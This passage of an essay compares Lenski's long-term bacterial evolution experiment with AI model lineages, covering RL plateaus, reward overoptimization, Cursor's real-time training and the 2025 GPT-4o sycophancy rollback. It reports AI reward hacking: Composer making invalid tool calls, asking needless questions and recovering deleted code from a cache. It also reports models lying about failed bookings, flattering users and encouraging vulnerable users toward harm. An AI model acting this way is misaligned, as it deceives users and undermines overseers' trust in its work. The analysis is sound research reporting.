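The flasks have always contained citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron, at about eleven times the concentration of glucose. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. In 2003 one flask, Ara−3, turned unusually cloudy. It held several times as many bacteria as before, because some of them had begun to eat the citrate.

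Lenski's team noticed the cloudiness at about generation 33,000, then used the frozen samples to trace the first citrate-eaters to between generations 31,000 and 31,500. A gene for bringing citrate into the cell is normally off when oxygen is present, but a stretch of DNA had been copied in a way that switched it on. At first this gave an advantage of only about 1%. Extra copies of the gene and other mutations then made the advantage much larger.

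Zachary Blount and others in the laboratory also restarted Ara−3 from frozen bacteria of various ages. Citrate use evolved another 19 times, but only in bacteria from after generation 20,000. They concluded that earlier mutations, perhaps useless in themselves, had made the change possible. Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues disputed how unusual the change was. By starving bacteria for longer with citrate available, they obtained 46 separate citrate-eating mutants within 12 to 100 generations, and they attributed the long wait in Lenski's experiment to his daily transfers. Lenski replied that his reruns had also produced such mutants within weeks, and that in his experiment the change still depended on the earlier mutations. The other eleven populations had not evolved citrate use by generation 80,000.

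Neither the hyperbola nor the power law could have predicted this jump. Both describe the average of many small improvements, and the fitness of Ara−3 at generation 30,000 gave no sign of the change. The standard competition does not work for bacteria with a food source their competitors cannot use, so Wiser and his colleagues dropped Ara−3 from their data once it could use citrate, and the 2015 study left it out altogether. The smooth curve therefore describes only populations that had not jumped. A similar problem could arise with AI if a model acquired an ability that made the old test meaningless.

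### What AI lineages lack

Because the experiment had twelve populations, researchers could see that rapid early gains were typical and citrate use was unusual. A commercial AI lineage usually has no parallel lineages retrained from the same checkpoint with the same aims. If its flattery rises over five updates, outsiders can't compare it with such lineages to learn whether the rise was likely or a matter of chance.

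The environment of AI lineages is not constant, since their targets often change. But the bacteria kept adapting in a nearly constant environment, so continued change in an AI lineage does not prove that its target has changed. Researchers can keep the target constant in training experiments, but not in the market.

Commercial records are also short. The bacterial curves with and without a ceiling differed by 0.03 only after about nine times as many generations as the hyperbola needed to reach half its total gain. If an AI lineage followed curves of the same shape and reached the halfway point after five updates, the same difference would appear after about 45 updates, or nine years at the pace of GPT-4o's first year. AI models may not follow these curves, but a few releases without gains would be weak evidence of a limit.

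Researchers can revive the ancestor in the bacterial experiment, and this is the one advantage of the experiment that AI could match or even improve on. Stored weights do not age, and copies are exact. Reproducing a model's old behaviour also requires keeping the rest of the system that served it. For most commercial models, only the provider has the whole system, and outsiders lose access when the provider retires a version.

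A developer that kept its old checkpoints could also run an experiment like Blount's. OpenAI, for example, could take the GPT-4o checkpoint from before the April 2025 update and retrain it several times with the same rewards but a different random order of data each time. If nearly every copy became sycophantic, the rewards would be the likely cause. If only one in twelve did, the company would have to look for a rarer cause, perhaps in the checkpoint's earlier history.

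## Training experiments on whether gains level off

Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning can choose a set of tasks and a reward, then keep both fixed while they train one model for longer and longer. Companies rarely keep the target constant in this way. The researchers usually pick mathematics or programming problems because a program can check the answers. Gains typically shrink as training continues, but the level at which performance stops improving depends heavily on the training method.

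### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI training chip) on reinforcement learning runs for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours to train a model with 8 billion weights repeatedly on about 53,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. Its pass rate was the share of attempts that were correct.

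They describe the pass rate R after C GPU-hours with this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. In the longest run B was 1.70, which means the model makes 76% of its gain by twice C_mid, 91% by four times and 98% by ten times. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of computing. When B is 1, the formula is the hyperbola from the bacterial experiment.

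Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. It gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the extended curve closely matched the results from the next 50,000 hours. The formula always has a ceiling, so a good fit doesn't prove that one exists, but the measured pass rate did flatten near 0.65. They also fitted a power law with an adjustable ceiling to the same data. It put the ceiling at 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solved every problem at every attempt. Leaving out the data from before 5,000 hours lowered that to 0.74. The wrong curve therefore predicted too high a limit here, whereas with the bacteria it had predicted one that was too low.

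### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues then varied one part of the method at a time. Some changes mainly affected how fast the model improved. For example, the model reached about the same ceiling sooner when the chips that generated answers kept working while other chips updated the weights.

Other changes raised the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches of problems, a larger model, and more room for reasoning also raised it. A model allowed 32,000 tokens per answer improved more slowly at first than one allowed 14,000, then overtook it, so comparing the two early in training would have favored the worse method.

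Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings that differed by up to about 0.02, so smaller differences mean little. The effect of a change also depends on the rest of the method. When the researchers combined their best choices and then undid them one at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling, including the one without the precise arithmetic.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the S-curve against a simpler rule in which every doubling of computing adds the same number of points. That rule has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail for any score with a maximum of 100%. The researchers trained one copy of a 14-billion-weight model, Qwen3-14B, on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. The S-curve and the simpler rule both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. The researchers then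 continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computing.

The scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling. The other model's scores levelled off, and the S-curve predicted its later scores better. A modest change in the training data was enough to determine whether a plateau was visible. Forecasts were also less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics, and scores on individual tests were more erratic than the average. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that both formulas can approximate the same learning process over a limited range, so a good fit to either one is weak evidence of how scores will behave late in a run.

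### A plateau that gave way

ProRL, an NVIDIA project, trained a small model with 1.5 billion weights for an unusually long time. After about 3,000 steps, its scores had nearly stopped improving. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training the model from that point in two separate runs, one with the original 16 attempts per problem at each step and the other with 512.

| Attempts per problem | Extra training (hours) | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning puzzles |
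|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With 16 attempts, the mathematics score stalled and the puzzle score rose and then fell back, but with 512 attempts all three scores kept rising. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method, rather than a limit of reinforcement learning, caused the plateau.

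One proposed explanation is that training can make rare correct answers even rarer. An update makes the successful attempts more likely, and because probabilities must add up to one, it can make correct answers that weren't sampled less likely. If a correct continuation has a probability of 1%, 16 attempts will all miss it 85% of the time, but 512 attempts will all miss it only 0.6% of the time. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens among 128,000, updates based on small samples sometimes made correct tokens less likely, but updates based on very large samples did not.

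The gains are small, though. After equal training time, the model with 512 attempts was ahead by an average of a third of a percentage point over more than 10,000 results. Liu and colleagues calculate that this lead is very unlikely to be due to chance, but their calculation accounts only for chance differences between test problems, not between training runs. The final gaps in the table, of 1.0 to 1.6 points, are smaller than the two-point margin that Khatri and colleagues estimated for repeated runs of a different method. Repeating both runs would show whether the difference is reliable.

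A training run may also contain improvements that none of its checkpoints shows. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) introduces SURGE, a method that recombines the weight updates from a finished run. The paper reports that, without further training, the recombined models beat the best checkpoint in tests ranging from a 1.5-billion-weight mathematics model to a 7-billion-weight programming model.

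### Loss of variety

Selection needs variation, and reinforcement learning tends to use it up. Researchers measure the variety in a model's choices by their entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06, and a certain choice has zero.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, for 2,400 steps each. On average, 76% of the gain in accuracy and 73% of the loss of entropy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, both figures were above 93%. Accuracy, R, followed entropy closely:

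R = −a exp(H) + b

The numbers a and b depend on the model and the training data. Since entropy cannot fall below zero, accuracy cannot rise above b − a. For example, if a were 0.2 and b were 0.7, accuracy would be 30% at an entropy of 0.69, 49% at 0.06, and at most 50%. For one family of models, Cui and colleagues used the first 36 training steps to predict accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of about one percentage point.

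Entropy falls because the tokens that earn high rewards are mostly ones the model was already likely to produce. Rewarding a rare token raises entropy, but this happens less often. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same relation and adds that well-chosen limits on the size of each update can protect against the fall in entropy.

Cui and colleagues got the same formula with three training algorithms that differed in how they scored an answer relative to others. Khatri and colleagues also found that variations of this kind made little difference, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that ceilings depend on the method. Cui and colleagues raised the ceiling by limiting updates on the tokens that caused most of the entropy loss. verl's *Recipe*, a page in a training library's documentation, gives average improvements over a standard method of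 2.0% for a 7-billion-weight model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-weight one.

Keeping entropy high is not enough by itself to sustain gains. In the experiments of *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), mathematics scores suffered both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too large. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which entropy stayed high while accuracy repeatedly rose and fell. It also found that the method from Cui and colleagues slowed the loss of entropy but did not prevent every kind of collapse. In one series of runs, the model did well early on, but its answers later became shorter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that other researchers have improved models by deliberately lowering entropy, and questions whether entropy directly affects performance. Low entropy may therefore be a warning that a run is about to level off without being the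 cause.

A model can still change in other ways when its accuracy levels off. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

Training can also raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts, and after training it solves one in 90% and never solves the other. Its average success rate has risen from 10% to 45%, but given a thousand attempts at each problem, it would now solve only one instead of both. Cheng and colleagues often found this pattern in mathematics when they compared models before and after training, using 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original model rarely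 solved, mathematics training instead increased both success on one attempt, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of puzzles solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%.

After training, the average number of different strategies in the model's written reasoning fell from 3.24 to 2.66 per question, across 240 questions. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model may have used some of these strategies too rarely for them to show up in 16 attempts.

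### When the proxy keeps rising

A program can check a mathematical answer fairly reliably, but no such program exists for most conversations. Developers therefore often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when a model is trained heavily to score well on such a proxy for human preferences.

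"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large reward model in place of human raters, because collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive. The large model's scores were treated as the true scores. Smaller reward models were trained on them to serve as proxies, and language models were then optimised against these proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell.

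They measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and the "growth regret" of Lo and Zhao is an example of it. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

true score = d (α − β ln d)

and for a simpler method, in which the model writes several answers and the proxy picks the best, it followed

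true score = d (α − βd).

α is how fast the true score improves at first, and β is how strongly further optimisation reduces that improvement. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the score peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. The table uses invented values, with α = 1 and β = 0.4 for the true score. It uses the same formula for the proxy, with β = 0.1.

| Distance d | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
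| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.86 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 3.45 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 6.34 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 9.02 | 0.07 |

The true score peaks at a distance of about 4.5. A developer who saw only the proxy score would continue past that point, and by a distance of 12 nearly all the improvement in the true score would be gone. Larger reward models and more data to train them on gave better true scores in the experiment.

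The true score came from another model, so the formulas may not describe human judgment exactly. The proxies also stayed fixed during training, whereas a company that collects new ratings after each release can correct some of a proxy's errors before the next release. The new ratings may still have the same bias as the old ones.

### Loss of plasticity

A network that has trained for a long time can also become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained one network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy was as high as 89% on an early task but had fallen to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler linear network. Many of the network's units had stopped responding to anything. Resetting a tiny share of the least useful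 units during training kept the network able to learn.

The evidence from language models is less direct. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Jacob Springer and colleagues compared two versions of a small model, OLMo-1B, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of fine-tuning, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% worse on several standard tests. The researchers argue that longer pretraining made the weights more sensitive, so fine-tuning did more damage to what the model already knew. In the image experiment, by contrast, the network became worse at learning new tasks.

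The run with 512 attempts suggests that the model from ProRL could still improve after 3,000 steps, so it had not simply lost the ability to learn. But these runs covered only one or a few kinds of task and were much shorter than many years of updates to the same weights. A company can also avoid the problem by starting again from a newly pretrained model, though this is expensive.

### Lineages of self-copying models

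The experiments so far each followed a single model through training, but Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, followed lineages in which each model produced its successors. Most of the models were tiny, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights. Each had learned to write out a text that Hintze calls its genome. This text was a computer program that built a new model and trained it to write the same text. Any mistake a model made in writing the text became a mutation that its descendants could inherit.

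In one experiment, 100 models competed under a fixed computing budget. Models that copied themselves accurately and with little computation left more working offspring. The ancestor was designed to be poor at copying, and only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations the average was 92%, mainly because of two mutations that changed how the models trained.

An earlier version selected parents only for how fast they copied themselves, using speed as a proxy for successful reproduction. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

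Hintze also followed three longer lineages with one parent at a time. At each step, he tested several offspring and continued from the best one that worked, even if it was worse than its parent. Each lineage carried different content:

- One carried a controller for a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. Selection depended on the game score, which rose from 0.475 to 0.8 in 8 steps, 0.9 in 41, and a perfect 1.0 in 107.
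- Another carried 100 facts that had no effect on selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. The question "Sport played at Wimbledon?" had become "Sporo played at Wimbledon?"
- The last carried a short story, also without any reward for preserving it. In 300 steps it shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes and its meaning moved steadily away from the original.

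The facts are better evidence of random drift than the story is, because selection in both lineages favoured copying that used fewer resources, and a shorter story needed fewer. Each lineage was also a single example, so it is unclear how typical its rate of change was. In the lineage with the game, even part of the copying machinery decayed. A mutation in the second step doubled the resources needed to make a copy and persisted because resource use did not affect selection there.

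We cannot use these rates to estimate how fast unselected traits would drift in a line of commercial models, because companies do not rebuild their models from an error-prone text.

In another version, models copied their weights directly and added small random changes. Their average score in the same game rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, then stalled. Most populations with the highest mutation rate died out, but twelve stopped changing because mutations had turned the instruction that altered the weights into a comment, which the computer ignored. These populations levelled off because they had lost their source of variation, although much better scores were possible.

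Training on a model's own output can also cause a lineage to lose knowledge. Earlier research found that when models learn from other models' text for several generations, rare material disappears first and quality eventually collapses, unless real data keeps being added. Hintze trained a new model from random weights on text written by the language model Qwen3-0.6B-Base. After 2 billion tokens, the new model had recovered about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. It kept more of the facts that the parent had been most confident about. The experiment covered only one generation and could not show whether performance would level off below the parent's with further training. Companies that train on AI-written text can avoid much of this loss by keeping the old weights and mixing in human-written data.

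### How closely this resembles deployment

The longest runs are comparable in size to some commercial ones. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model, on an older type of chip. Developers have since greatly increased the amount. Cheng and colleagues cite a report from Meta that the training scores of its commercial model Muse Spark rose by a steady amount each time the number of training steps grew by a given factor. Those scores measure performance on the training tasks, so they are weaker evidence about performance on new ones.

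The larger difference is that these experiments keep the method and tasks fixed. A flat curve shows where one model stops improving with one method on one set of problems. Between releases, a developer can change the model, the method and the problems, and in the experiments, many such changes raised the level at which gains stopped. A lineage can therefore keep improving even if every training run in it levels off. It would reach a lasting plateau only if the developer stopped finding helpful changes, and no single run can show when that will happen.

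The tests also closely resemble the training problems, whereas people ask deployed models for many other things. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on identical mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tests moved in opposite directions. In some of Khatri and colleagues' runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while the score on problems held out from training kept rising, so the held-out score alone would not have shown the plateau.

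Finally, most of these experiments rewarded answers that a program could check, while a chatbot's developer has to rely partly on proxies such as users' approval.

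## Models updated from user feedback

Most AI companies train a chatbot on fixed data and the judgments of paid raters, then release a new version every few months. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also trains some of its models on how users respond to them, and it can release updated versions several times a day. This is the closest public example of continuous selection in a product, although almost every figure about it comes from Cursor.

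### Learning from accepted suggestions

Cursor first used the method for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key or ignore it, and the model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so the company has plenty of data on what people accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

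0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that.

Each update calculation is valid only for suggestions from the version being updated, so Cursor has to release every new version to users before it can train the next one. In September 2025, each round took one and a half to two hours.

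Jain reports that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 25 of 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54. The model seems mostly to have learned when not to make a suggestion. This kind of improvement is limited because rejections can't fall below zero.

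A company can also decide that it has been rewarding the wrong thing. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub says it first optimised its programming assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate. It then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, and began to optimise for other measures too, such as how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

### A new checkpoint every five hours

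Composer is Cursor's model for longer programming tasks, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains the model on real use. Software in the editor records how people respond to the current checkpoint, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, which it uses to adjust all of the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint, including on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

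The whole cycle takes about five hours. At full pace, it would produce about 1,750 checkpoints a year, compared with five major updates in GPT-4o's first year. As with Tab, speed matters because training on data from an older checkpoint would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

At this pace, losses too small to detect between consecutive checkpoints would also add up quickly. If each checkpoint were 0.05 points worse than the last on some test, the loss would reach five points after 100 checkpoints, or three weeks.

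Cursor also ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, with these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response (latency) | −10.3% |

The first two changes are small. If the change is relative and 10% of users sent dissatisfied follow-ups before, about 9.7% would do so afterwards. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the margins of error or the number of checkpoints between the two versions. They chart Composer's training score over successive checkpoints, but that score measures the reward, which can keep rising while the model gets worse.

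### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Cursor has found two ways in which Composer learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work.

Composer often calls tools, for instance to read a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so it received no negative reward on those attempts. This was probably because training made failed attempts less likely but didn't discourage invalid calls, which therefore became relatively more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

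In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, and it could not lose any reward for code it had not written. Tab also gets zero reward for doing nothing, but it has an incentive to make a suggestion once the suggestion is likely enough to succeed. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in Composer's reward meant its incentive to hold back never reversed in this way, and that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if staff had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

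Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in simulated training, because people who need working code will object. That may be true of obvious failures, but needless questions could have improved one measure in the A/B test, the share of edits that users keep. In an invented example, Composer makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 72, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 10, so they keep 82% overall. If Composer asks questions instead of making the risky edits, users keep 72 of 80, or 90%, but have ten fewer useful edits.

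### From Composer 1 to Composer 2.5

A longer series would show whether improvement is slowing down. The longest public series that uses a single edition of a test is in Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which compares three Composer models with Kimi K2.5, the open Moonshot AI model on which Cursor built Composer 2. The scores are percentages, and Cursor ran the tests itself.

| Model | CursorBench-3 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
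|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Scores on CursorBench rose 6.2 points from Composer 1 to 1.5 and 17.1 points from 1.5 to 2, with no sign of a plateau. Part of the second gain may come from a better starting model, Kimi K2.5, which did better than Composer 1 on the two public tests even without Cursor's training.

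Composer 2.5, released on May 18, 2026, avoids this problem because it started from the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that it scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, about six points higher than Composer 2.

Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on CursorBench 3.1, two points above Composer 2's published score on an earlier version of the test, CursorBench-3. Digital Applied's *Composer 2.5* (2026), a post on a marketing firm's blog, puts the gain at 11 points when both models are tested on version 3.1. If so, Composer 2 would score only about 52% on the newer version, and anyone comparing the two published scores would wrongly infer a plateau. The blog is a weak source, though its figure for SWE-bench Multilingual matches the published scores.

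The comparison shows that the same base model could still improve after Composer 2, but improving it took much more training. A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the computing for Composer 2 went into its base model, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). The Decoder reports that Cursor's own training made up 85% of the computing for Composer 2.5. If the remaining 15% went into the same base model, the computing for Cursor's own training rose from about three times the base model's to nearly six times.

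Cursor also selected and created harder tasks during the training run, because Composer had come to solve most of the ones it was given. The company used 25 times as many artificial tasks as it had for Composer 2, and some of these led to new exploits. In one case, Composer was supposed to rebuild a deleted feature but instead recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file.

None of this shows what user feedback contributed. Cursor attributes the improvement to harder tasks, more training and a new way of giving the model written hints, and does not mention real-time training. By restarting from the Kimi checkpoint, the company may also have discarded any changes user feedback had made to Composer 2's weights.

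Outside testing confirms that Composer 2.5 is a strong model but provides little evidence of how fast it is improving. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it came third on a programming index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Composer 2.5 may also be the last model in the series built on this base. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* reports that Cursor was training its next model from scratch, and Cursor has since worked with its new owner, SpaceX, on the Grok models.

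### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a single release instead of a stream of checkpoints, but users' approval influenced both its training and the decision to release it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published on April 29, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI published a longer explanation on May 2.

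According to that account, the reward based on users' ratings was one of several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The invented scores given earlier for a frank and a flattering answer show how this can happen. The frank answer scores higher as long as accuracy makes up more than two thirds of the total weight. Suppose accuracy starts with 90% of the weight and each of three changes would lower its share by ten percentage points. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal a problem, because any one of them leaves accuracy at 80% and the frank answer still scores higher. All three together lower it to 60%, and the flattering answer then scores 0.72 to the frank answer's 0.68.

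Before OpenAI released the combined model, its offline test results looked good in areas such as mathematics, programming and personality, but none of the tests for release measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model, but some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the offline and A/B results than to the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

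The A/B tests were a poor check on the training because they also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that has learned to win approval by flattering people will score well on a test that measures approval.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could tell that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

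The problem may have started before this update. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the model's sycophancy. OpenAI could easily have missed a gradual increase because none of its release tests tracked sycophancy.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. Later versions therefore had to meet different criteria.

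### Training on simulated users' approval

Researchers can apply this kind of pressure for longer than a company would, because no real users are at risk. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on the approval of simulated users. In each round, other language models played users who talked to the current model and rated its answers as positive or negative. The researchers then trained the model on these ratings and used the new version in the next round, continuing until the ratings stopped improving.

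The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and at first behaved well in most situations. Within a few rounds it began to behave harmfully, and it got worse as training went on. In one situation, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. Similar problems appeared in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

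Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of users in the therapy-like conversations who rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Tests based on averages would have trouble detecting this behaviour. If 2% of users were vulnerable, a tester who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none that involved a vulnerable user. A standard test without such users might never trigger the behaviour. When the researchers ran existing tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, it scored no differently from the original model.

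Adding safety examples did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on standard tests. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking situation, this stopped the trained model from falsely claiming success, but it then learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

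The simulated users may not react as real people would, and the researchers call one of their situations unrealistic. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long. Training on longer conversations, of up to ten steps, was unstable and did not make the model noticeably more harmful. The experiment shows what a model can learn from approval when some users reward harmful answers, but not how common such users are.

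### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied persuasion in sales, elections and social media. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles, with 1,024 of each for training and 1,024 for testing. For each item, the model being trained wrote two messages, and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them. One training method taught the model to write more like the winning message. A second method, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience had thought of both messages.

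Training made the messages slightly more persuasive. With text feedback, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. Real people also chose the trained model's pitches 56% of the time, in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou ran this check with real people only for Llama's sales pitches.

They then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages in which it found each kind, before and after training with text feedback.

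| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

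Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. But all except populism stayed below 8%. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%.

The abstract also pairs some gains with the wrong harms. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from Llama models trained by different methods. The 6.3% gain is actually a win rate 6.3 percentage points above 50%, and the method that produced it increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

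Not all of the results fit the idea that deception spreads because it helps models win. Training Qwen only on winning sales pitches raised its win rate by just 0.08 points, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Some of that increase might come from retraining itself rather than from what the audience preferred. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help separate the two effects.

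Disinformation on social media rose in Qwen and fell in Llama, which brought the two models closer together. Perhaps this audience responds best to a moderate amount of exaggeration and both models were moving toward it, in which case the trait would eventually level off. Two models are too few to tell, and each went through the training data only once. The experiment also didn't include rival companies whose models keep adapting to one another, since both competing messages came from the same model.

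### Whether any of these lineages levelled off

The only plateau here is in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, where the ratings stopped improving. But they chose to end training at that point, and the users and situations stayed the same throughout. The plateau was also in user approval, which the models had gained partly by lying to users or encouraging harm.

The commercial cases show changes over a few days or months. Cursor and OpenAI both changed their rewards or release criteria when they found a problem, so later versions had a somewhat different target. Composer was still improving at its last comparable release. The five-hour updates have only one A/B comparison, which can't show whether later checkpoints improved less than earlier ones.

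Cursor could test whether its model has plateaued by keeping one old checkpoint unchanged and giving it to a small random group of users every month. If the newest checkpoint's lead over the old one stopped growing while the five-hour updates continued, that would be much better evidence of a plateau than anything these companies have published.

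## Repeated tests of one service under the same name

Outsiders can't see a company's rewards or retrain its checkpoints, but they can ask its service the same questions on two dates and compare the answers. Researchers who did this have found some very large differences. Most were changes in behaviour, and in at least one case the model had probably not changed.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

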